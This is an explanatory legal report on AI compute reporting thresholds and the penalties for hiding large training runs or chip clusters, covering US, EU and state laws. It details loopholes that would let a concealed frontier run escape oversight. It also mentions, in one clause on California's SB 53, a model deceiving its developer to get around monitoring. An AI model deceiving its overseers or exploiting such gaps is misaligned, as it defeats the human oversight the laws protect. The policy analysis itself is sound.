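# Penalties for evading AI compute reporting rules and running concealed training clusters

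## How AI compute is counted and what counts as hiding it

Training an advanced AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which specialised chips carry out over weeks or months. "Compute" means both that arithmetic and the hardware that performs it. Since 2023, several governments have adopted or proposed rules that require companies to tell an authority when they train a very large model or assemble a very large group of chips, though some of those rules have since been dropped. The consequences for a company that hides a training run or cluster depend on what it had to report and what its managers knew when they failed to report it.

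A floating-point operation (FLOP), or operation for short, is one arithmetic step by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a one followed by 25 zeros. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled rather than its speed. A cluster is a group of AI chips networked so that they can work on one task, and its capacity is the combined speed of its chips. US export rules have their own measure of capacity, aggregate TPP. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute or capacity above which a legal duty applies.

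Regulators care about dangerous capability and use compute as a proxy for it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend this proxy on the grounds that more training compute tends to produce a model that makes fewer errors, such a model tends to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm. They concede that each of these relationships is loose. Compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, from the model's design and the amount of data, whereas nobody can test the capabilities of a model that does not yet exist. Large runs also need scarce hardware. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a handful of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips and that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Anyone who wants to hide a large run must therefore hide a great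 many chips or hide what they are being used for.

### From chips to operations

NVIDIA lists a top speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second for its H100, a widely used AI chip, in the 16-bit number format common in training. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page explains that the speed without sparsity is half as large, which gives a peak of about 10^15 operations a second. Real training falls short of this peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another. If we assume training reaches 40% of the peak, each chip delivers about 4×10^14 useful operations a second.

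Ten thousand such chips perform 4×10^18 operations a second, or about 3.5×10^23 in a day. Dividing the target by the daily total gives the length of the run:

| Cluster | Time to 10^25 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1.5 million H100-equivalents | 5 hours | 46 hours |

The bottom row corresponds to the largest data centre in *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. The row gives a sense of scale and does not describe an actual run. Every figure doubles if the chips run at 20% utilisation, and halves if the run uses an 8-bit number format, in which the H100 is twice as fast.

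The number of chip-hours, by contrast, does not depend on cluster size. At the assumed rate, 10^26 operations take about 69 million H100-hours on either 10,000 or 100,000 chips. Companies that rent out chips already bill by the chip-hour, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out, so their invoices contain much of the data an authority would need for its own count.

Training compute can also be estimated from the model itself. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes this method alongside the hardware-based one. A common rule of thumb multiplies six operations by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would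 therefore take about 3.6×10^25 operations. The two counts should roughly agree, so a developer who understates one would have to understate the other to keep them consistent.

What belongs in the total is less settled. The EU's AI Act counts the main training run ("pre-training"), fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower data, and the generation of synthetic data. In 2024, Heim and Koessler favored counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. In 2025, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommended counting by default all computation that contributes directly to updating the deployed model's parameters, and observed that newer training methods had blurred the old boundaries. Without an industry standard, two honest engineers can disagree about whether a run close to a threshold exceeds it, though they are unlikely to disagree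 about a run at three times the threshold.

### Three things a law can make reportable

A law can require developers to report training runs above a threshold, which is set as a total number of operations. The EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk is 10^25 operations, and several American measures use 10^26.

A reporting rule can instead require whoever owns or operates a cluster of chips to report it once its capacity reaches a threshold. Heim and Koessler stress that such a rule applies to mere possession, since the same machines can train a new model or run a finished one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) tabulates the thresholds in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Three of them name a capacity at which licensing or monitoring would start, ranging from 16 H100s to 10^18 operations a second, or roughly 1,000 H100s at peak speed. A thousand H100s would need about 290 days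 to reach 10^25 operations, so a cluster rule can bring hardware to an authority's attention long before any run on it crosses a training threshold.

The law can also cover rented chips, which many developers use remotely to train models in someone else's data centre. The company that rents out the chips, called the compute provider, must then run a know-your-customer check (who the customer is, who owns it and what it will use the chips for) and report certain customers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for such checks and reports on foreign customers of American cloud companies, and the Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

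A company might evade these duties in three separate ways, and a statute that covers only one leaves the other two available. It might declare its cluster but hide a training run inside it. It might rent chips under another firm's name, so that the provider unknowingly reports the wrong customer. Or it might operate a concealed cluster, meaning one above a threshold that its operator deliberately hides from the authority entitled to know about it. Barnett warns that smuggled chips make concealed clusters harder to find, because the chips may lack the formal records that supply-chain tracking and financial intelligence depend on.

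### Mistake, avoidance and evasion

Suppose a law requires developers to report every training run above 10^26 operations. A developer forgets to count the compute used to generate its synthetic data, so it arrives at 9×10^25 when the true figure is 1.1×10^26, and it breaks the law by mistake when it files nothing. A rival that plans a run that actually stops at 9×10^25 has not broken the law, even if its managers chose that figure with the threshold in mind. This is lawful avoidance, and every threshold creates an incentive for it.

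A company reports falsely if its engineers logged 2×10^26 operations for a run but it tells the authority the run took 9×10^25. Active concealment goes further by giving the authority no reason to ask, for instance by putting the cluster in the name of an unrelated business. Both are evasion, which means deliberately defeating a legal duty by concealment, false statements or artificial arrangements. Concealment is harder to enforce against, because a false report at least leaves a document that an inspector can compare with invoices and electricity bills.

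The boundary between avoidance and evasion is not always this clear. When a developer finds a better algorithm and needs less compute, Heim and Koessler call the result "natural progress rather than active circumvention attempts", which seems right. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, is harder to classify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists it as a way to obtain comparable capability while staying below a threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds outsourcing, "creative ways" of accounting for compute, moving data centres to countries with lighter rules, and structuring, which means splitting one activity into parts that each stay below the threshold.

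Few of these are evasion on their own. A company that moves its chips abroad has lawfully avoided the reporting rules unless they apply to conduct in other countries. A company that splits a training run has broken a reporting duty only if the statute treats the parts as one run or forbids the splitting itself. A legislature that wants to prevent either result has to write a broader duty, because heavier penalties do not apply where no duty has been breached.

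### Civil penalties, crimes and states of mind

A civil penalty is money that a regulator or court orders a company to pay for breaking a rule, and it does not create a criminal record. In common-law countries, the authority usually has to show only that the breach more likely than not happened. Many civil penalties apply regardless of what the company knew or intended, although a deliberate breach may raise the amount. A criminal offence leads to prosecution and, on conviction, a sentence, which can include prison for individuals but not for companies. The prosecutor must meet a much higher standard of proof, which in common-law countries is beyond reasonable doubt.

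Most serious crimes also have a mental element, the state of mind that the prosecutor must prove. The developer that left out its synthetic data, for example, was negligent if a careful developer would have included that data. It was reckless if a manager saw a real risk that the total exceeded 10^26 and still filed nothing, and it acted with knowledge if the manager knew that it did. Wilfulness usually also requires that the manager knew the law demanded a report and chose to defy it. Courts do not draw these lines uniformly, and American courts interpret "wilfully" differently from one statute to another.

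Some of the features that make compute useful to regulators would also help a prosecutor prove that a developer knew how large its training run was. According to the AI Act, training takes considerable planning, including allocating compute in advance, so developers can know before training ends whether they will cross the threshold. Heim and Koessler put the rental cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, using a price per chip-hour that they call rather optimistic. A company that has budgeted that much will struggle to claim it didn't know the size of the run, though it may treat a small fine as a business expense. The owner of a cluster likewise knows roughly how many chips it bought. A compute provider knows less, because much of its information is what the customer chose to disclose. An offence that required actual knowledge would let off a provider that deliberately avoided asking,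 so recklessness seems a better standard for providers.

### The objection from better algorithms

Critics of compute thresholds object that the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". If a model that needs 10^26 operations today soon needs a tenth of that, a company could build it below the threshold without having to report or hide it.

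Estimates of how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 estimate of roughly two to six times a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 tests. They used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much extra compute improves capability, and from that how much of the remaining progress came from better methods. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, but results from the three families ranged from no change to fiftyfold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), guesses tenfold,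 with an 80% range of two to fifty, and admits that his guess might change from day to day. The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, where Barnett works, and its headline figure depends on subjective weights for different capability levels.

These measurements are poor, but even the low ones are a problem for a fixed threshold. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations takes 10^25 after about two years. At sixfold it takes fifteen months, and at sixtyfold less than seven. A job that would have occupied 10,000 H100s for 290 days then needs only 1,000 for the same time, and a cluster of that size is much easier to hide. Barnett extends the trend to the point where one consumer graphics chip would be enough and compute-based rules would no longer work.

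The usual reply is that a threshold is a filter that regulators can update. Crossing it should trigger a report and a closer look, and tests of the model itself should settle what follows. The AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold and also designate individual models below it. Whether an update should raise or lower a threshold depends on the purpose of the rule. Erben and colleagues want thresholds to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models at any time, which means raising them, because frontier training compute has been growing fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. Barnett wants to keep anyone from reaching a fixed level of danger, which means lowering the threshold to cover smaller and more numerous clusters. Updating the threshold works well for the first purpose, but for the second it mostly delays when someone reaches that level of danger.

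Efficiency gains may help small hidden clusters more slowly than the headline rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the largest gains appear only at large scale, and that small developers have seen much less of them. But its experiments stop at about 10^18 operations, and its results reach 10^23 only by extrapolation, which the Epoch AI essay calls heroic. The same essay credits much of the progress to better data, including distillation, which a small operator can also use.

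Another gap is the compute used when a finished model answers a question, which can also raise its performance. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing training-compute regimes it surveys attaches a duty to this use, though it still considers thresholds "a useful pre-screen".

A movable threshold complicates punishment. Criminal law generally requires that people could have known the rule when they acted, so a regulator that lowers the threshold in March cannot fairly prosecute someone for failing to report a run in January that was below the threshold at the time. The statute has to specify which threshold applies to a run already under way. Each reduction also brings in smaller companies and university laboratories, which have fewer lawyers and are more likely to make honest mistakes. This is a reason to reserve the criminal offence for deliberate evasion and use civil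 penalties for mistakes.

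## The US plan to make companies report large computing clusters

For about fifteen months, US policy was to require anyone with a very large AI cluster to report it to the government. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. Companies developing powerful models had to describe their training plans, their model security and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the reporting rules applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) and to clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. The order's provisions on foreign cloud customers relied on a different statute from the reporting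 rules.

The power to demand these reports came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president steer industry towards military needs and collect information from businesses. On 26 January 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Major developers and compute providers answered, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. But the order called for ongoing reporting, so in September BIS proposed a standing rule in the Federal Register (2024).

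BIS had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The rule would have added section 702.7 to the federal regulations on industry surveys, but in July 2026 that part still ended at section 702.6 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Trump's 2026 order on advanced AI expands voluntary oversight but does not require licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The later bills on data centre reporting would still need to pass Congress.

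### What companies would have had to report

The proposed rule applied to "covered U.S. persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law (including their foreign branches), and any individual located in the United States. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It estimated that the paperwork would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours for each of 15 companies.

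The reporting duty applied to any company conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or acquiring, developing or "coming into possession of" a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second and networking faster than 300 gigabits a second. It also applied to companies planning to do either within six months.

Suppose a company decides in March to finish such a cluster by September. It must email BIS by 15 April, because the April notification covers everything planned until 15 October. BIS then sends questions, which the company has 30 days to answer. If BIS finds the answers incomplete, the company has 14 days to resubmit them, and BIS can send them back again. If BIS only wants clarification, the company has seven days, though it can ask for longer. Further notifications are due on 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. Once the company has nothing left to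 report, it must confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

Those confirmations would have helped a prosecutor, since a company that secretly carried on would have had to lie in writing seven times. But an operator that hid its cluster from the start would never have had to confirm anything, because the requirement would have applied only to companies that had already notified BIS.

The questions had to cover training activities, ownership of the finished model, security measures and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. The list did not include a cluster's location or size, although Biden's order had required companies to report both. BIS could still have asked about them, because the list was not exhaustive.

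An article on Mondaq (2023), a site that publishes legal commentary, called the order's requirements "extremely broad", partly because they covered planned activity. Advance notice helps an authority that wants to inspect a cluster before anyone trains on it. But the duty to give notice is a weaker basis for a criminal charge, because plans change and a company can disagree in good faith about when an idea became a plan. Signed chip orders and approved budgets would settle that question in most cases.

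### How many chips reach the threshold

The number of chips needed to reach the threshold depends on the number format, which neither the proposed rule nor Biden's order specified. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* described 16-bit as the most likely reading, because AI companies usually quote their performance in that format. An H100 peaks at about 9.9×10^14 16-bit operations a second without the sparsity shortcut, so a cluster would need roughly 101,000 of them to reach 10^20.

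In 8-bit format the same chip is twice as fast, so about 50,500 would be enough. Biden's order did not exclude sparsity either, and counting it would halve the number again, to about 25,000. The proposed rule ruled that out by specifying performance "without sparsity". It also counted multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations, so a company could not halve its total by counting them as one. But the owner of 60,000 H100s still could not have told from the text whether it had to report them, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the owner wilfully broke the rule.

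Even on the 8-bit reading, the threshold is far above the capacity of a cluster of 10,000 H100s, which can complete 10^26 operations in about ten months. The owner of such a cluster would never have had to report the hardware. The training run itself would have been reportable, but if the owner had not reported it, BIS would have had no record of the chips to prompt an inquiry. The highest capacity threshold among the international proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* is about a hundred times lower than BIS's, which was better suited to surveying the leading companies than to finding hidden clusters.

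### Why possession matters

When a developer releases a model, outsiders can test it and estimate how much compute its training took. They cannot do this when a company trains a model only for its own use, and the records of the run are on the company's own servers. To enforce a duty to report training, the government would have to obtain those records and prove what the chips calculated.

If companies have a duty to report the cluster itself, the government has much less to prove: that the chips existed, how they were connected and who controlled them. Suppliers, builders and electricity companies hold evidence of all this, so the case doesn't depend on the operator's own logs. The government also doesn't have to prove what the company used the machines for. The drawback is that the duty also covers owners who do nothing dangerous, though reporting takes little effort for an owner with 100,000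 AI chips.

The proposed rule's wording weakened this advantage. Biden's order covered anyone who "possesses" a large cluster, whereas the rule covered "coming into possession" of one, a one-time event. A company that had completed its cluster before the rule took effect could have argued that it had nothing to report. BIS's introduction to the rule shows that BIS meant to include companies that had already developed clusters, but criminal courts tend to resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favour. The rule also did not specify who possesses a cluster when one company owns the building, another owns the chips and a third rents them. A law aimed at concealment should name the responsible party and make continued possession reportable, so that every missed deadline is a new breach.

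### A $10,000 fine for a cluster worth billions

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, sets the penalty for withholding information. Anyone who "willfully fails to perform any act required" faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to one year in prison, or both. Congress raised the maximum fine from $1,000 to $10,000 in 1992 and has not raised it since.

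If an H100 costs $25,000, 101,000 of them cost about $2.5 billion, not counting the building, networking and power supply. The maximum fine is less than half the price of one chip. Even at $1 per chip-hour, renting out the cluster would bring in enough to cover the fine in six minutes.

For an offence of this grade, general federal sentencing law allows fines of up to $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for a company, or twice the gain or loss from the offence if that is more. Renting such a cluster for two hours would cost at least $200,000. A fine based on the gain could be far larger, but a prosecutor would have to show how much the company made by failing to report the cluster, rather than by running it. A false notification could also lead to a charge of lying to the government, which carries up to five years in prison. Failing to report at all would probably have carried a maximum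 of only one year in prison.

The prison term is therefore the only part of section 705 likely to worry a large company's managers, and it requires proof that the violation was wilful. A prosecutor could easily prove this against a manager who ignored three letters from BIS. The prosecutor would need internal messages or a witness to show that a manager who never contacted BIS knew about the duty to report.

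Section 705 provides no fine for careless breaches. Under the existing survey regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can subpoena a company and then ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. A company that defies the court is in contempt, and a judge can impose penalties that grow until it complies. The Act also lets the government seek an injunction against anyone who is breaking it or about to. These powers could do more than a $10,000 fine to make a known company answer, but BIS can't use them against a cluster it hasn't found.

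The survey regulations have the same weakness, because the duty to respond falls on "every person who receives a survey". An operator that BIS doesn't know about receives no survey, so hiding a cluster from BIS, however large, is not in itself an offence under these regulations. The 2024 proposal would have changed this by making the cluster itself trigger the duty to report.

### Foreign owners, network speed and secrecy

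The definition of a covered person depended more on nationality and place of incorporation than on where the chips were. A company incorporated abroad could have owned a cluster in Texas without being a covered person, although individuals working there would have been. An American company's foreign branch was covered, but a subsidiary incorporated abroad was not. BIS could argue that the Defense Production Act concerns American industry, which is a fair reason to leave out a foreign company's cluster in its own country but a poor reason to leave out one in Texas. The existing survey regulations handle this better because they let BIS excuse a company with no physical presence in the United States and otherwise don't distinguish by nationality.

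The networking test distinguishes a cluster from unconnected machines in the same building. Biden's order counted only machines in a single data centre with links above 100 gigabits a second. BIS dropped the single-site condition, so that a cluster spread over several buildings could count, but raised the minimum speed to 300 gigabits a second. Machines joined by slower links fell outside the rule, however many there were. A fixed speed tells companies clearly what counts, which matters when the penalty includes prison. But it reflects current engineering practice, and a training method that needed less communication between chips would make slower clusters more useful without making them reportable. A better definition would presume that machines passing the speed test form a cluster, and would also cover any group of chips that its operator uses on one task.

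Companies had reason to worry about giving the government a list of the country's largest AI clusters, and BIS itself called the information extremely sensitive. Section 705 forbids officials to disclose confidential information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of national defence. An official who wilfully leaks it faces the same maximum fine and prison term as a company that wilfully withholds it. This protection weakens a company's excuse for not reporting, but it also makes enforcement harder. A journalist or neighbour who notices a huge new data centre cannot check whether its owner has reported it, so only officials can spot what is missing from the register.

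### Doubts about the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act was written to mobilise factories for war, so it is an unusual basis for quarterly reports on AI safety tests. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned the Act into a general-purpose economic tool by stretching the meaning of national defence. He mainly criticises subsidies, but his complaint applies to reporting too.

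In reply, BIS reasonably pointed out that section 705 allows the president to require reports from "any person" where necessary or appropriate, and that Congress specified in 2003 that this power covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence. BIS added that makers of military vehicles, signals intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI models, so the government needs to know who can build the most capable models and whether those models are reliable and secure against theft.

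This justifies a survey more easily than a permanent reporting duty. Section 705 also requires an official to define the scope and purpose of each inquiry beforehand and to confirm that adequate data are not available elsewhere. A rule that lets BIS add questions every quarter is hard to reconcile with those conditions. A defendant could also have cited the Paperwork Reduction Act, which bars penalties for ignoring a federal information request that lacks a valid approval number. BIS planned to reuse the number for its general industry surveys, and a company facing prosecution could have disputed whether that approval covered the new reporting requirement. The rule never took effect, so no court had to decide either point.

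The Act also expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, but let it lapse in October and November 2025. If the rule had been in force, a quarterly notification would have been due on 15 October, during the lapse. Section 705 is worded to last two years longer than the rest of the Act, but the U.S. Code's editorial notes also refer readers to the expiry clause. A company that skipped the notification could therefore have argued that it no longer had to report. The Act still allows prosecution of anyone who broke the law before a lapse began.

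Congress later extended the Act to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap funding law that Trump signed on 3 September extended defence production authorities again, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). BIS could still use the Act to send AI companies another survey. A lasting duty to report clusters, with penalties proportional to the cost of the cluster, would need its own statute.

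## Reporting duties and fines in the EU, California, New York and Illinois

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois already have laws that make AI developers accountable to an authority. The duties in all four apply to models and their developers, and none of the laws requires anyone to report a cluster.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
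| Training threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue test for the main duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Authority | European Commission | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Earliest filing | Within two weeks of knowing the model will cross the threshold | Quarterly summary of risks from internal use | Ownership disclosure before developing a model | Ownership disclosure before developing a model |
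| In force | August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, some duties 2028 |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not registering | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not registering |

### The EU's two-week deadline

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a class defined by "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has these capabilities. Under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. This applies even if the provider thinks the model is harmless, though it can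 include its counter-arguments with the notification. The provider must also give its compute estimate and explain how it calculated it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

If the Commission learns of an unreported model, it can itself designate the model as posing systemic risk. It must also publish a list of systemic-risk models, so outsiders can notice if one is missing, which they could not do with BIS's confidential reports.

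The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it will apply these rules. They do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A provider may choose its own method of estimating compute if it believes the result is accurate to within 30%. That margin would not cover a company that reported 9×10^24 operations for a run its engineers had logged at 2×10^25. When a model is distilled into a smaller one, the compute used for the original counts towards the smaller model's total, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

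The EU guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A company could therefore take a model trained with 9×10^25 operations, add 2.9×10^25 of its own, and owe no notification, although the addition alone is nearly three times the EU threshold. The state laws count later fine-tuning towards the total but have no comparable rule for outsiders, so it is unclear whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's model must also count the compute of the original run.

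The notification duty does not cover narrow models, however much compute they take. The guidelines' examples are models that only play chess or model the weather. The state laws likewise cover only models designed for general use, so a specialised biology model trained with 10^26 operations would probably fall outside all four statutes. Biden's order had set a threshold a thousand times lower for such models.

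Article 101 of the Act lets the Commission fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" breaks the rules. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. The same maximum applies to a provider that gives misleading answers to a formal request for information. The Commission does not have to prove wilfulness, which an American prosecutor would have to prove under section 705 of the Defense Production Act.

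The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. No fine was publicly known in early October 2026. A fine within those two months would have been very quick, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply.

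### Three states with one template

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in the AGORA database of AI laws). Most duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a parent company with revenue above that threshold cannot avoid these duties by training through a subsidiary that has none.

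A large developer must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. When it releases a model, it must publish a transparency report. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. It must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, which can include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring.

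None of these documents has to state how much compute a model took or where the developer trained it. The law depends on the 10^26 figure, but the state cannot check that figure from the filings. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend better definitions by January 2027 and to consider whether outsiders could verify which developers the law covers.

California's law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. This probably does not cover a false compute figure, since a claim that a run took 9×10^25 operations is not, on its face, a statement about catastrophic risk. California would have a better case over the company's failure to publish the documents required of large developers above the threshold. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. A September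 2026 CNA explainer on American disclosure law mentions this fine but no case in which California has sought it.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The first version allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment cut these fines to $1 million and $3 million and adopted California's revenue test. The amended law repeats most of California's duties and shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours.

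New York mainly adds a registration requirement. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement names the company, its offices, its contacts and, if the company is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The state can fine a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected.

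The statement covers the company but not its models, training runs or data centres. The state could change that without new legislation, because the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the supervising office prescribe the form and consider further reporting requirements. Total training compute would be an obvious addition to the form, and the clusters used would be even more useful.

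Illinois became the third state to adopt the template when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies New York's registration duty and fines, but requires companies to renew the statement every year. From 2028, large developers must also publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and might well find a training run the company had not declared.

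All three states reserve their million-dollar fines for large developers. A smaller developer must still publish a basic transparency report on release and must not lie about catastrophic risk, but these provisions set no fine for violations. A start-up with rich investors and no revenue could afford the roughly $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimate for a training run of 10^26 operations and still fall outside the penalty provisions.

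### If the developer releases its model

A hypothetical privately held company with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a model with 2×10^26 operations in 2027 and tells nobody. The run takes about two months on 100,000 H100s. Its staff work in California, New York and Illinois, and the company has never filed anything with any authority.

If the company then sells access to the model in Europe and the United States, it breaks all four laws. The training compute is twenty times the EU threshold, so disputing the counting method won't exempt the company, which should have notified the Commission within two weeks of approving the run. The maximum fine is about $60 million. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and losing the European market might cost the company more than the fine.

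California could seek $1 million for the missing framework and another $1 million for the missing transparency report. New York could seek $1 million for the missing framework and $3 million for the missing report, plus $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a year, without a disclosure statement. Illinois could charge the same daily fine, although its framework duty would not yet apply. The three states' fines would probably total less than $10 million unless a court counted many separate violations, which it might do because the statutes do not define a single violation. Renting the chips would have cost about $140 million by Heim and Koessler's estimate.

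Few companies would try this, since customers can test a released model and its quality alone would raise questions about how the company trained it.

### If the developer keeps it

If the company never releases the model and only its own staff use it, it may not have broken EU law. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, interprets the Act as covering only models placed on the EU market. Article 3(63)'s definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(8) excludes research and development before release from the Act's scope. Article 3(3) defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market.

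The duty to notify, the fines and the Commission's power to demand documents all apply to providers, so a company that lets only its own researchers use its model can argue that it isn't a provider.

One of three arguments for a wider reading is based on the notification deadline. The two weeks can begin when the provider learns that its model will meet the condition, which usually happens well before release. If nobody became a provider until release, the early deadline would have no effect. But the deadline makes sense if it applies to developers that intend to release, and the Commission could prove intent from launch plans or customer contracts. A company that says it has not decided whether to release would be much harder to catch.

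The guidelines also treat internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service supplied to others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A hidden model that answers European customers' emails or screens job applicants in Paris would probably qualify. One that helps engineers write code for a product is borderline, because the company could argue that its engineers would have managed without it. A model used only for AI research would not qualify.

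The boldest argument relies on recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, which exempts models used for purely internal processes but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Commission could read this as denying the exemption to the largest models. But a recital only guides interpretation and cannot create a duty that the articles leave out, and "relevant obligations" may mean only those that already apply. A court would be reluctant to uphold a $60 million fine based on this sentence alone.

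The Act therefore probably applies to a hidden model that runs a European service, but probably not to one kept for research, even at twenty times the threshold. No court has ruled on this. But if the company distilled the hidden model into a smaller one and sold that in the EU, the original's compute would count towards the smaller model's total, and the company would have to disclose the hidden run or lie about it.

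The state laws reach further when a model is not released. California does not require a transparency report in that case, because the law ties the report to release, but it still requires a framework for any frontier model, and the framework must cover internal use. The quarterly summary is less useful because it covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk, so a company can avoid reporting by not doing assessments.

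The registration rules in New York and Illinois apply most directly, because a company has to register before it develops a frontier model there, even if it doesn't plan to release it. New York's definition of a developer covers anyone who has started a run and intends to pass 10^26 operations. The Illinois definition doesn't include intent, so the company could argue that no frontier model exists until the run passes the threshold, which in this example happens halfway through.

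An established developer that hides a second model is in a stronger position than this newcomer. It has already registered and published a framework, and it has no new form to file because its disclosure statement does not list models. Whether the concealment is unlawful depends largely on the framework, which the company wrote itself. If the framework promises an assessment of every model before extensive internal use, skipping the assessment is a violation that carries a fine of up to $1 million, though a vague framework may mean there is no violation.

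Location matters too. A company that trained and used the model entirely in Texas would very probably be outside all three state laws.

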